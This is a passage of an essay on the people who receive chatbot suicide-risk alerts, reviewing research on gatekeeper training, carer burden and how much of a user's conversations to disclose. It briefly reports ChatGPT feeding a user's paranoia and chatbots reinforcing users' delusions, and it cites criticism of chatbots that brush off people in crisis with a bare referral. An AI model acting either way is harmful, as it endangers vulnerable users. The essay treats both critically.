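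OpenAI's page for trusted contacts gives much the same advice as these courses, so a contact who reads it carefully learns a fair part of what a short course teaches. But they get no practice, and they may have to help someone after only a few minutes' reading. Austria's national suicide prevention programme runs a one-day, eight-hour course with role-play and case discussions, led by trainers with at least five years' experience of counselling or treating suicidal people. Courses for relatives can be much longer. *Family connections vs treatment at usual optimized in the treatment of relatives*, the plan for a Spanish trial, describes 12 weekly two-hour sessions for relatives of people with suicidal behaviour.

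### From knowledge to the person in danger

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the results to a common measure called *d*. This is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If *d* is 0.5, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people, compared with 58% if *d* is 0.2 and 50% if training makes no difference.

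Morgan, Ross and Reavley combined 18 controlled trials of Mental Health First Aid, which had 5,936 participants in total. Their results for the first six months after training are below. The last column gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, there may be no effect.

| Outcome | Comparisons | d | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of mental health first aid** | 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
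| **Intention to help** | 3 | 0.55 | −0.08 to 1.18 |
| **Confidence in helping** | 12 | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| **Amount of help given** | 9 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| **Quality of help given** | 2 | −0.01 | −0.22 to 0.19 |
| **Mental health of the people helped** | 2 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |

The effects of training are mostly smaller for outcomes further removed from the training itself. Trained people know more and say they help somewhat more often. There is no sign that they help better, but only two comparisons measured this. The estimated effect on the people they help comes from only two trials, one of schoolteachers and one of university students. It is consistent with no benefit or with a small benefit that would be well worth having if it reached many people.

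Even the firmer results need caution. Apart from the knowledge test, nearly everything in the table is self-reported, and most participants knew whether they had taken the course. When the comparison group took another mental health course, the two groups generally didn't differ significantly, so learning something about mental health may matter more than learning this particular plan. The gain in knowledge also fades, from a d of 0.72 right after the course to 0.31 a year later. That matters because a trusted contact might wait years for a first alert.

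### The Australian parent trial

Most people in these trials were employees or students. For linked parents, the most relevant study is Morgan, Fischer and colleagues' (2019) *Does Mental Health First Aid training improve the mental health of aid recipients?* They randomly assigned 384 Australian parents with a child aged 12 to 15 to either the 14-hour youth version of Mental Health First Aid or a 15-hour Red Cross course in ordinary first aid, including resuscitation, wounds and poisoning. The Red Cross course was also useful to parents, but it wasn't expected to affect a teenager's mental health.

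Interviewers telephoned parent and child separately at the start, after one year and after two. They didn't know which course the parent had taken. Kitchener and Jorm, who developed Mental Health First Aid, were both on the research team, so bias against the course is unlikely to explain its disappointing results.

After a year, the parents who had taken the mental health course knew more than the others (d = 0.43), were a little more confident (d = 0.26), and gave slightly better answers when asked how they would help a teenager in an imaginary case (d = 0.22). After two years, only the difference in knowledge was still statistically significant (d = 0.26).

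The teenagers' mental health did not differ detectably between the two groups. By their own answers, the share with a likely mental disorder halved over two years in the mental health group, from 12.6% to 6.2%, and stayed at about 7% in the first aid group. That drop is weak evidence that the training helped, because the mental health group started out worse and the final figures represent only five teenagers out of 81 and five out of 69.

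The team also found no difference in the support that teenagers received. Interviewers asked parents whose child had had a mental health problem what they had done about it, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 12 against the course's action plan. Both groups averaged between 2 and 3 every time. Even parents with 14 hours of training described doing little of what the course recommends. They may have done more than they reported, since a father who sat and listened to his daughter for an hour might not think to mention it.

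The trial's main problem is its small numbers, as the teenagers' own ratings show. After one year, 8 of 22 teenagers in the mental health group said their mother had supported them very well, against 6 of 10 in the first aid group. A year later, the figures were 8 of 20 and 2 of 11. The training is very unlikely to have made mothers worse and then better. With so few teenagers, the percentages vary a lot by chance.

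The trial lacked *statistical power*, meaning it had a poor chance of detecting an effect even if there was one. The team had calculated that it needed 990 families, so that about 128 of the teenagers would have a mental health problem during the study. It recruited far fewer, partly because parents found it hard to commit to a two-day course. Of the parents assigned to the mental health course, 70% attended. After a year, more than a third of parents had dropped out of the interviews, and only 32 teenagers reported a problem at each follow-up. The results make a large improvement in parents' support unlikely, but are consistent with a medium improvement or none.

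Another explanation Morgan and colleagues consider is that the parents learned the material but didn't use it. In earlier research, the quality of what people said they would do correlated at 0.27 with the quality of what they later did, so intentions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in behaviour. Much of the rest may depend on things a course can't easily change, such as how well the two people get on and whether the one in trouble is ready to accept help.

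### The dispute over Mental Health First Aid

In 2023, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health and well-being*. The review covered 21 trials with 22,604 participants, almost four times as many people as the 2018 review, but the reviewers still couldn't conclude whether the training improves anyone's mental health. A commentary from Evidently Cochrane, the organisation's blog, urged researchers to measure people's mental health instead of what trainees know, and to run trials big enough to give a definite answer.

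Supporters of the training objected. The University of Melbourne's *Mental health first aid training works* (2023) warned that such talk could mislead the public about well-researched benefits and put people off a valuable course. Claire Kelly of Mental Health First Aid Australia (2023), which runs the training, said that the effects of a supportive conversation are deeply personal and hard to measure in numbers. Kelly was also a researcher on the parent trial.

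Both sides have a point because they are talking about different outcomes. The training does teach people things, and an employer who wants staff to be less afraid of the subject may reasonably pay for it. But a provider sends an alert to help the user, and nobody has yet shown that the training benefits users. Such a benefit is hard to measure, which explains the lack of evidence but doesn't justify assuming that the benefit exists.

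### Do trained people ask, and does anyone attempt suicide less often?

Courses that deal only with suicide have a similar record. Mo and colleagues review a randomised trial of QPR with 342 school staff. A year later, the trained staff felt far more able to help (d = 0.95), but they were barely more likely to ask students about suicide (d = 0.11) or refer them to help (d = 0.09), and neither behavioural difference was statistically significant. In another study, school staff who had taken QPR reported questioning fewer potentially suicidal students and making fewer referrals than untrained staff. The researchers took no measurements before the training, so the two groups may already have differed.

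Another study in Mo and colleagues' review tested whether more practice helps. All 91 school staff and 56 parents took about an hour of QPR training, and one group spent another 25 minutes rehearsing the conversation. That group showed better skills immediately afterwards (d = 0.46). Three months later, the difference had shrunk to d = 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, and the two groups had made about the same number of referrals.

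The strongest test of whether staff training prevents suicide attempts is SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), a trial that Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published in 2015. They randomly assigned schools to one of three programmes or to a comparison group that received only educational posters. In the first programme, teachers and other staff took QPR, a two-hour interactive lecture followed by an hour of role-play, according to the review *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*. In the second, pupils learned about mental health and coping with stress. In the third, professionals screened pupils for risk. After 12 months, the programme taught to pupils had reduced suicide attempts, but the staff training had no detectable effect on them.

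Teachers see hundreds of pupils, few of whom confide in them, so this result may understate what a chosen friend could do. Some evidence also supports training. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* (Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues, 2023) cites an American study that found lower suicide rates in regions where a youth suicide prevention programme had trained gatekeepers than in comparison regions. That study didn't assign regions at random, so something else about the regions might explain the difference. The paper also mentions several studies in which a programme that used pupils' peers as gatekeepers was associated with fewer suicide attempts.

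Plöderl and colleagues' own study covered 427 people who attended the eight-hour Austrian course. Six months later, their knowledge and confidence had improved by between 0.60 and 1.06, but measures of their behaviour had risen by only 0.12 to 0.24. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers could match only 91 people's later answers to their earlier ones. Most participants were professionals, and about a quarter worked in mental health. If a full day's training changes the behaviour of nurses and social workers this little, reading a web page probably doesn't change a family member's behaviour much.

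### Short online courses for families

An online course that people take alone at home is a closer comparison with the trusted contact's web page. Since 2021, the Dutch foundation 113 Suicide Prevention has offered a free course of about an hour, based on QPR, for anyone worried about a person aged roughly 12 to 25. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026) studied 9,182 people who took it. Several of the researchers work for the foundation.

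Only 1,142 of the participants were relatives, friends or others with a personal interest. They rated their own knowledge lower than the professionals did before the course, but nearly as high afterward. On a scale from 4 to 20, their average rose from 9.9 to 15.8, compared with a final 16.1 for professionals. These figures leave out about 40% of the informal group and 15% of the professionals, who never completed the questionnaire after the course.

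Three months later, only 913 of all participants were still answering. Of these, 40% had talked with a young person about suicide and 27% had helped one find support. Neither knowledge nor confidence at the end of the course predicted who would do either. Relatives and friends were more likely than professionals to have had the conversation, probably because many of them took the course with a particular person in mind. People who had taken further training were also more likely to have talked with someone, but this doesn't show that the training made them do it, because someone whose nephew is suicidal has a reason both to talk to him and to take another course.

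Of the participants who described what happened, many found it easier to use the word *suicide* and felt less afraid of saying something wrong. Others met resistance, often because the young person didn't want their parents to know. One participant insisted on telling somebody but let the student choose between her parents and her doctor, and she chose the doctor. Others looked for professional help and found long waiting lists. Nearly nine in ten of these accounts came from professionals, so we can learn little from them about how such conversations go within a family.

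*Parent Education for Responding to and Supporting Youth with Suicidal Thoughts (PERSYST)* (McKay, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) studied 127 parents in Australia who took a short online course, LivingWorks Start. The parents became more confident and more inclined to seek help for a child in crisis. The researchers also reported that the course reduced stigma, but withdrew this finding in a correction because they had scored the questionnaire wrongly. This study, too, had no comparison group.

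Newer work is mostly about making courses better at what they already do. *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* (Chakouch, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether a new Australian online course was at least as good as QPR at raising trainees' confidence. In the Dutch study, though, trainees' confidence didn't predict action. *Key Components and Barriers in Web-Based Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training* (Ferlatte, Gareau and colleagues, 2026) found little agreement on how to design such courses. The providers rely on a single page of guidance for a relative or friend, and no randomised trial appears to have tested guidance of that kind.

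### Is it safe to ask?

OpenAI tells trusted contacts that asking someone about suicide doesn't put the idea in their head. Research supports this, though many people fear that asking might do so. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* combined the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. None of the studies that another team reviewed in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the adults or adolescents asked.

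Asking about suicide may even help a little. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* reports a small fall in suicidal thoughts after people took part in such research, nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults. Asking also seems safe for younger children. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues, who repeatedly asked preadolescents about suicidal thoughts, including some who had previously had them.

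In most of this research, though, the person asking was a researcher or clinician, often with a standard questionnaire and a plan for what to do if the answer was yes. A frightened mother may ask in tears, or in a tone that makes it obvious which answer she needs to hear. The studies show that the question itself doesn't plant the idea, but not that every way of asking is equally good. The editorial *How to Ask About Suicide?* says the best way to ask still needs empirical study.

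Still, an untrained friend or relative is probably better off asking a clumsy question than asking nothing. If she stays silent because she is afraid of causing harm, she loses a chance to learn how serious things are, and researchers have repeatedly looked for harm from asking and not found it.

### The case for lay help

The best reason to involve untrained people is that professionals often aren't there. According to Plöderl and colleagues, most people who die by suicide had no contact with a mental health professional in the preceding year. Young people in particular often prefer to turn to their family. But about half of Dutch people with suicidal thoughts don't talk about them to anyone, according to von Spreckelsen and colleagues, so a friend who asks may start a conversation that would otherwise never happen.

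Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, apply this reasoning to chatbots. They start from *community helper* models, another name for the gatekeeper approach, in which teachers, religious leaders or peers learn to notice a crisis, calm the person and connect them with further help. They quote an early advocate who wanted to find "the well-trodden paths in the community which troubled people use in seeking help". Chatbots are now one of those paths. Kaveladze and colleagues object that some chatbots give a person in crisis little more than a standard helpline referral, largely to protect their developers from liability. A teenager who is opening up for the first time may take this as a rejection and not try again.

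They would rather have the chatbot itself act as a community helper. It would ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation, and work out with the user what to do next, for example by finding a local support group or rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It should also tell users that trained humans are more reliable.

Several of the authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot, and Microsoft Research supported the paper. Two work for LivingWorks, the company behind the course in the Australian parent study. They disclose all this. Both companies stand to gain if people accept the paper's argument, though that doesn't refute it. The paper also recommends that governments consider protecting developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support.

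The argument is strongest as a criticism of chatbots that break off a conversation when somebody most needs it. It is weaker as evidence that community helpers work, since trials of gatekeeper training show little effect on the people being helped. It only partly supports alerts to families, because community helpers are lay people *with training* who have usually taken on the role before anyone needs them. A trusted contact has at least accepted the role, but a linked parent may not know they have it.

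### What carries over to someone who gets an alert

A lay overseer's situation differs from that of a course participant in ways that could make the results either better or worse.

Gatekeepers have to notice the danger themselves, and courses spend a good deal of time on warning signs, which take up one lesson in three in the Dutch course. When an alert is correct, the recipient doesn't have to spot the danger. The recipient is also asked to contact a particular person now, whereas most people who take a course may not meet anyone in danger for months. This lack of opportunity may explain much of the gap between what trainees intend to do and what they do. If so, people would do more after an alert than the weak effects of gatekeeper training on behaviour suggest.

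OpenAI's guidance also has the advantage of timing. People partly forget what they learn on a course within months, but the alert links to the guidance, so the contact can read it just before calling. Similarly, in ordinary first aid, an emergency operator talks a caller through resuscitation, but the operator can also answer questions. A contact who wants that kind of help has to ring a crisis line.

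Knowing the person well can help or hinder. The user chose the trusted contact, whereas the pupils in the school trials didn't choose their teachers, and someone who knows how the user normally sounds may hear that something is wrong. But Morgan and colleagues point out that conflict at home can make it hard for a parent to help, and that school staff can hand a student over to a colleague if they don't get on. A trusted contact usually has no colleague to hand over to. She may also be so upset that she forgets everything she has just read, and rehearsal might help with that in a way a web page can't.

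An alert also makes for an odd start to the conversation, because the recipient knows only that a company thinks the person may be in danger. A trained gatekeeper can say what worried her, such as that the person has stopped seeing friends or said something strange at dinner. If the person says it was nothing, the recipient of an alert has no detail with which to gently disagree.

Even a good conversation may not be enough. Gatekeeper courses end with a referral because a friend can't treat the illness or solve the problem behind the crisis. Morgan and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of first aid may depend on the person then getting enough professional help. Where the waiting list is six months long, the contact may help a great deal by keeping somebody company through a bad night, but still have no professional care to send them to the next day.

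It seems reasonable to expect an untrained person to do the simple things: call, ask, listen, stay with him and get emergency help if he is in immediate danger. Nothing in the research suggests that this requires a certificate. But it also gives no reason to think that a page of advice makes people good at the harder parts, such as judging how serious the risk is or persuading someone who refuses help.

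Chatbot providers could test whether training helps more easily than anyone else. The parent trial needed 990 families because most teenagers would have no mental health problem during the study, whereas every alert concerns someone reviewers already think may be at risk. OpenAI could send half of its willing contacts the present guidance and give the other half something more, such as a short practice conversation or a call from a trained adviser, then ask both contacts and users how things went. To detect an effect as small as the 0.14 in the table, it would need answers about roughly 1,600 alerts.

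## What does the role cost the person who takes it on?

Someone who agrees to be a trusted contact may never hear from OpenAI again, or she may get a single message and then spend a year worrying whenever her brother doesn't pick up the phone. Nobody appears to have studied how family and friends in this kind of role cope. But there is a fair amount of research on people who care for a relative or friend after a suicide attempt, and there are some early accounts from the families of people with chatbot-related delusions.

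### How researchers measure burden

*Caregiver burden* is the strain that looking after someone puts on a person's health, time, money and relationships. *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men* (Hofmann, Springer and Wagner, 2025) separates two kinds. *Objective burden* covers effects an outsider could measure, such as money problems, isolation and restrictions on daily life. *Subjective burden* covers what the carer feels, including worry, shame, low mood and physical complaints. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a friend who has made only two phone calls may still lie awake worrying.

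Researchers often measure the burden on carers with the Zarit Burden Interview, which dates from a 1980 study of people caring for elderly relatives. Carers rate how often they have each of 21 experiences, from 0 (never) to 4 (nearly always), and answer a final question about intensity, also scored from 0 to 4. Total scores range from 0 to 88. Because carers report how they feel about losing time or money, not how much they have lost, the score reflects subjective burden more than objective burden.

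*Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors* (Maple, Wayland and colleagues, 2021) used this questionnaire with 435 Australian adults who were supporting someone after a suicide attempt or had done so in the past ten years. The researchers accidentally left out one question, so the highest possible score was 84. The average was 47, a little above the middle of the scale, but scores varied widely (standard deviation 17). On a separate measure of general distress, the average carer fell in the band that Australia's statistics bureau classes as high. More than half of the carers (54.5%) felt poorly supported in their caring, 18.9% felt well supported, and the rest were neutral.

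Maple and colleagues then estimated how burden varied with each answer when the others stayed the same. These are some of the clearer results.

| Carer's answer | Change in burden for each extra point | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact of the attempt on the carer** | +2.8 | +1.4 to +4.3 |
| **Closeness to the person** | +1.8 | +0.3 to +3.2 |
| **Frequency of contact before the attempt** | +1.7 | +0.5 to +2.9 |
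| **Adequacy of the person's healthcare** | −1.1 | −2.0 to −0.2 |
| **Confidence in supporting the person** | −1.9 | −3.0 to −0.6 |
| **Adequacy of support for the carer** | −2.8 | −3.9 to −1.6 |

A carer who felt very well supported would score about 11 points lower for burden than one who felt not at all supported, if their other answers were the same. OpenAI advises Trusted Contact users to choose somebody they know well and can usually reach, but in this survey, carers who were closer to the person they cared for, or in more contact with them, reported a greater burden.

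Maple and colleagues' survey cannot show whether support reduces carers' distress, because it was *cross-sectional*, meaning that each person answered only once. They write that distress fell after carers received adequate support, but exhausted carers may instead judge the same help more harshly. A third factor could also explain both answers. For example, a man whose wife recovers quickly has less to cope with and needs less support before he calls it adequate. The survey also left "support" undefined, so one person may have had a counsellor in mind and another a neighbour who brought dinner.

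The carers were also volunteers recruited through a mental health charity, and 90% were women. People who feel let down may be especially willing to fill in such a survey, so 54.5% is not a reliable estimate for carers in general. I still think support probably helps, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

### What carers live with

*A Systematic Review of the Experiences and Support Needs of Informal Caregivers* (Lavers, Andriessen and Krysinska, 2022) covers 21 studies, mostly based on interviews, of people caring for someone who had attempted or considered suicide. Carers often reported fear, constant watchfulness and strained relationships. Some wanted to watch the person closely but also to respect their privacy, and couldn't do both.

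One of the Swedish studies compared relatives of psychiatric patients who had attempted suicide with relatives of other psychiatric patients. In the first group, 59% often worried about a suicide attempt, compared with 25% in the second, and 56% had mental health problems of their own, compared with 35%. All these families were dealing with serious illness, so the risk of suicide seems to add to the strain, though the patients may have differed in other ways. Lavers and colleagues rated three of the four quantitative studies in their review as poor.

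*Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) combined 19 interview-based and similar studies, several of which also appear in the earlier review. Carers in 13 of the studies described monitoring the person for signs of danger, and one carer described being on "red alert 24 hours a day". Some carers slept badly for long periods. Some felt profound relief when they handed part of the responsibility to professionals. One carer, who was always anxious at home and at work, finally rested when the person was admitted to hospital, because somebody else was now looking after him.

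Professionals often gave carers little help or information. In another Swedish study, 42% of the people close to someone who had attempted suicide wanted to be involved in the person's outpatient treatment, but 11% were involved. Some parents in Northern Ireland found that staff stopped including them when their child turned 18. OpenAI's parent alerts also end at that age.

Supporting someone isn't always a bad experience. Of the people in a Swedish study who had given support after a suicide attempt, 57% called it a burden and 43% did not. Five American teenagers who had helped school friends told researchers they felt honoured to do it, and the experience was good for the friendships overall, though they also described being afraid and keeping secrets. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a friend who takes on the role when someone she loves asks her to may well feel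 the same.

### Standing by is different

A trusted contact who has had no alert has almost no objective burden, unlike these carers, who lived with a known danger, often for months. She might keep her phone on at night or feel uneasy about a holiday without reception, but most of the Zarit questions would barely apply to her.

A mistaken alert gives her a frightening evening and perhaps an awkward conversation. After a correct one, she may become a carer like those in these studies, which are a better guide to the months after an alert than to the wait before it. If her brother is still at risk, she may need to check in on him many more times after the follow-up that OpenAI recommends.

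Not all of this burden comes from the alert. A mother who learns from ChatGPT that her son is suicidal would probably have suffered whenever she found out, and finding out later could have been far worse. The role adds more to the burden of a friend who would otherwise never have known. A trusted contact can end up in the same position as someone in Marshall and colleagues' review, who told a suicidal friend's family what was going on. The friend was furious and felt betrayed.

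Other contacts will already be carers when they accept, since a user who has attempted suicide before has good reason to name the person who helped last time. Alerts might be a relief to a carer, because the system is also monitoring the user. But she can relax only as much as the alerts are reliable, and at present the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that he is safe. If she still checks on him every night and now listens for her phone as well, the feature has made her life harder.

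The contact may not be well herself, either. In the Australian survey, poorly supported carers reported more suicidal thoughts of their own than well supported ones. A user might understandably name a friend from a support group who has been through the same thing. OpenAI's advice on choosing a contact doesn't mention that an alert might be dangerous for the person who gets it, but the user could ask the friend whether it would be.

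### If the person dies

Contacts may fear blaming themselves for a death more than anything else about the role. The carer studies address this only indirectly. Maple and colleagues excluded 92 people because the person they had cared for had since died. Marshall and colleagues left out studies of bereavement, but found that even carers of people who survived often felt guilty about not having prevented the suicidal behaviour. This guilt was particularly strong in parents.

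Hofmann and colleagues interviewed 15 women in Germany who had lost a brother, son, partner or father to suicide within the past year. They asked mainly about the time before the death and didn't measure guilt. About half the women had been worried about the man in general, but only two had feared suicide. Three had felt reassured because the man was in therapy, and two because he told them he was fine. Five had stopped leaving him alone. One mother was thankful for the first Covid lockdown because she no longer needed an excuse to stay at home with her son. Only two of the 15 had received professional help for themselves, and a therapist discharged one of them after three sessions, telling her she could handle it.

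Another mother texted her son good night every evening. She remembered wondering "what happens, when I do not text him?" She had begun to feel that his life might depend on those messages, though nothing suggests that it did.

An alert could suddenly put a contact in her position. Most of the women in the study could truthfully say they hadn't seen it coming. But someone who slept through an alert, or who read it and decided to call after work, would have a timestamped message showing that she had been told. Apart from any legal fear, she might go over that hour for years. People who had no warning also torment themselves over what they missed, and we don't know which is worse. An alert that arrives in time may also prevent the loss.

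OpenAI's help page assures contacts that they aren't responsible, which is worth having, but they can still feel guilty. It would probably help more to tell people before they accept the role that alerts can arrive in the middle of the night, that nobody expects them to stay awake waiting for one, and that a person can die even when everyone responds quickly.

### Relatives who watch over someone's AI use without alerts

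Some people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot, for instance that it is conscious or that they have made a great discovery together. Some of their families already watch over their chatbot use without a formal role. Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's alerts cover such delusions, so relatives have to notice them on their own.

The largest collection of accounts from family and friends comes from the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group. Etienne Brisson started it in 2025, after a court ordered a relative of his into hospital for several weeks during a chatbot-related crisis. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which Brisson co-wrote, analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website. Ninety came from someone other than the user, including 40 from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

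In those 90 reports, 84% of the users had become isolated and 48% had had a relationship break down. Eleven reports mentioned divorce, and four described a death by suicide. People sent in these accounts because something had gone wrong, and the form asked directly about isolation, so the percentages don't show what usually happens. The form also asked only about the user, so we learn that a marriage ended but not whether the husband who wrote in was sleeping, working or seeing anyone.

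Watching over someone can be hard when they no longer recognise that something is wrong. Users had lost this insight in 60% of the accounts from relatives and others, compared with 22% of users' own accounts. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, by Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, likewise describes users who rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. A sister chosen as a trusted contact has an advantage over these relatives, whom nobody invited to interfere, because she can remind her brother that he asked her to check on him.

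Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes a retired woman who flew to her son's home after learning that he was using methamphetamine and had become absorbed in ChatGPT, which was feeding his paranoia. Some nights he wanted her in the house but not near him, so she sat at the top of the stairs and talked to him while he cried and shouted in the basement. A couple of times she texted a suicide hotline. She also had messages from Dex, a moderator who had contacted her when she joined the support group.

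Dex (a pseudonym) lost his marriage after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He told NPR that he now gives others what he wishes he had had, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Marie, whose mother has become close to a chatbot, values having somewhere to talk about the situation without wondering whether her husband is tired of hearing about it.

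The group has grown from about 200 members to roughly 400, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Somebody is online in its chat server at any hour, and it holds four video meetings a week for former users and their families. Relatives have their own channel because hearing a person fresh out of a delusion speak fondly of the chatbot can be painful. Moderators began screening new members by video call after people in crisis got in and argued for their delusions.

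Talking with former users can help relatives understand, but it also hurts. Dex learned that people in this state feel important and listened to, and wondered, "does that mean I wasn't providing that?" A sister who learns from OpenAI that her brother told ChatGPT what he hadn't told her could easily ask herself the same thing.

The moderators say the group offers peer support and doesn't replace therapy. Nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces relatives' burden, and people who found it useless have presumably left and aren't interviewed. The group depends on people like Dex, who are still dealing with their own losses, and on Brisson's savings from earlier businesses, which he told The Hustle might last another year and a half. This makes it a fragile source of support for overseers, but it offers things that the providers don't.

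### What would help, and what contacts get

Carers are fairly consistent about what they say they want. These are mostly wishes from interviews, though, and Maple and colleagues point out that few interventions to reduce carers' burden have good evidence. Most of the ideas below take little enough time or money to try anyway.

The easiest step is to talk beforehand. In a large Australian study in Lavers and colleagues' review, carers had taken on their tasks without agreeing on their role. Several of the German women had not told the man about their worries because they didn't know how to begin. OpenAI's sample sentences for this talk include a question about how the other person feels about the role, but they are mainly about the support the user would like. A contact also needs to say what she can't do, such as answer during night shifts, and to settle who else she may call and what she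 should do if the user doesn't reply. The user can send the invitation without discussing any of this.

Once an alert arrives, the contact needs somebody to call. "There was nobody to turn to," a carer told researchers in Northern Ireland. One of the German sisters said that her family could only look for advice late in the evening, when the counselling services had closed. OpenAI points contacts to helplines, where a trained listener can help them think through the next steps, and this may be its most useful guidance for the contact herself. But the listener knows only what she can tell them about the alert. A provider could run a helpline for people who have just received an alert, staffed by advisers who at least know how the alerts work.

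Carers in Lavers and colleagues' review asked for simple things afterwards, such as a follow-up call from staff, and some said that just being asked whether they were coping would have been worthwhile. OpenAI's guidance describes no further contact with the person who received the alert. A short message two days later could ask how the recipient is and say where carers can find support. It could also ask whether the alert was justified, which would give OpenAI information about its accuracy that would be hard to get any other way. Some people would find such a message intrusive, so they should be able to turn it off.

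A backup contact would let people share the responsibility. Some of the German families took turns staying with the man. A second person would also help when the first can't be reached, as happened in the Sona study. With two contacts, each may leave the call to the other, but the user could put them in order so that the second gets an alert only if the first doesn't respond. Until OpenAI allows more than one contact, users can give their contact the phone number of someone else who could check on them.

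### Leaving the role

An American study of people looking after a depressed and suicidal relative at home describes how they kept watching and stepping in until they burned out, after which some no longer wanted to be involved. A contact in that state can do little to help the user, and it would be better for both if she could step back before she burned out.

A person can decline an invitation by using a link, but someone who has accepted must go through OpenAI's support staff to leave, which can take up to a week. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. The delay keeps someone in the role after she has said she can't do it any more. It also seems to gain the user nothing, because an account can have only one contact and a replacement apparently can't start until the old one has gone. OpenAI could fix this by adding a link to leave.

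The emotional difficulty of leaving the role is harder to fix. OpenAI sends the user a neutral notice, which is kind, and suggests that the contact explain her decision herself if she feels comfortable. But a user who already feels like a burden may still see only a friend asking to be relieved of them. A considerate friend will expect this reaction and may stay in the role for years out of guilt.

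A contact would find it easier to step back if she could pause the role. Carers often ask for *respite*, a period when somebody else takes over, and a contact might need the same for a month after an operation or a death in her own family. Telling her friend that she will be back would be much easier for both of them than saying she is leaving. OpenAI's help pages describe only staying in the role or leaving it.

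Parents with linked accounts can quickly end the alerts by turning them off or unlinking the accounts, but a mother whose daughter is at risk will keep worrying either way, so that option does little for her. Sharing the alerts with the girl's father would help her more, but neither OpenAI nor Meta allows it.

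## How much should the overseer be told about the user's conversations?

Current alerts tell a lay overseer little more than that something may be wrong. A sister who gets one about her brother would probably like to know more, and might handle a call to him better if she did. But he may have had a reason for telling the chatbot and not her. If he expects her to hear about his conversations, he may tell the chatbot too little to set off an alert.

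### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose the brother lost his job a month ago and hasn't told his family. On three evenings this week he has written to ChatGPT about suicide, most recently half an hour ago. He has also written about his debts and how exhausting he finds his sister. The provider could tell her nothing, send only a warning, send a warning with a summary of the reason and the urgency, or show her the whole conversation.

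If the provider tells the overseer nothing, she can act only on what she notices herself. The user keeps his privacy, and the chatbot can still encourage him to call her. But he loses the chance that she will call him on a night when he can't bring himself to ask for help.

A warning without details, which is roughly what OpenAI and Meta now send, gives her a reason to call tonight but doesn't help her decide whether a call is enough or she should drive over. He loses control over who knows that he is suicidal, which may be what he most wanted to hide, but he can still decide whether to tell her about the job and the debts.

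With a summary, the overseer would learn that the user has talked about suicide on three evenings, most recently half an hour ago, that the reviewer considers it urgent, and that he is out of work. This would help her judge how fast to act. She might also mention that he is out of work, and he would realise how much she knows.

Some of these details reveal far more about him than others. The time of the conversation and whether there were earlier episodes add little to what the warning already reveals, but they are very useful to someone deciding what to do at ten in the evening. The reason is more private and usually less urgent, since she can ask him. An urgency rating would also help, but reviewers can misjudge, and she might wait until morning if they choose "moderate". Providers could therefore improve the present alerts a good deal by including the time and whether there were earlier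 episodes, without passing on anything else the user said.

A transcript would give the overseer the user's own words, and she might recognise a dark joke that a reviewer took literally. But she would have to find the important lines in a conversation that may be very long, with no training in what to look for, and she would also read what he said about her. He would lose the privacy of the whole chat, including the parts unrelated to his safety. Some bills would still give parents chat histories.

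### What parents and experts want

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with parents and specialists in child development about AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States between May and August 2025, five of them in a pilot. The main study had eight parents and 13 experts, four of whom completed only part of it. Participants commented on excerpts as they read them, taken from conversations on the companion service Character.AI that young people aged 13 to 21 had donated. The researchers used excerpts because full conversations could take up to 40 minutes to read, which is also a practical objection to sending transcripts in an emergency.

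Many of the parents wanted alerts about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying as well as suicide, and one wanted to know about even the most minor conversation of this kind. The experts would send alerts only for crises, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and otherwise have the chatbot suggest a helpline or a trusted adult. They worried that monitoring would destroy the openness that makes a companion useful. One said of teenagers whose parents could see everything, "They wouldn't feel safe, because they'd feel like they're just being monitored."

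Parents also tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk, whereas experts looked for a pattern over time. The experts didn't entirely agree, though. One would answer a fleeting mention with a hotline number and tell the parents only if it kept happening, while another thought any mention should be reported, as it would be in a counselling session. Parents and experts therefore disagree fairly little about the suicide alerts that OpenAI and Meta send. Both groups would tell parents about a serious risk, and they differ mainly on how soon to do it and what else parents should hear about.

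Both also preferred context and guidance to raw transcripts. They suggested telling parents how often a subject had come up, how serious the risk seemed, and how to start talking about it.

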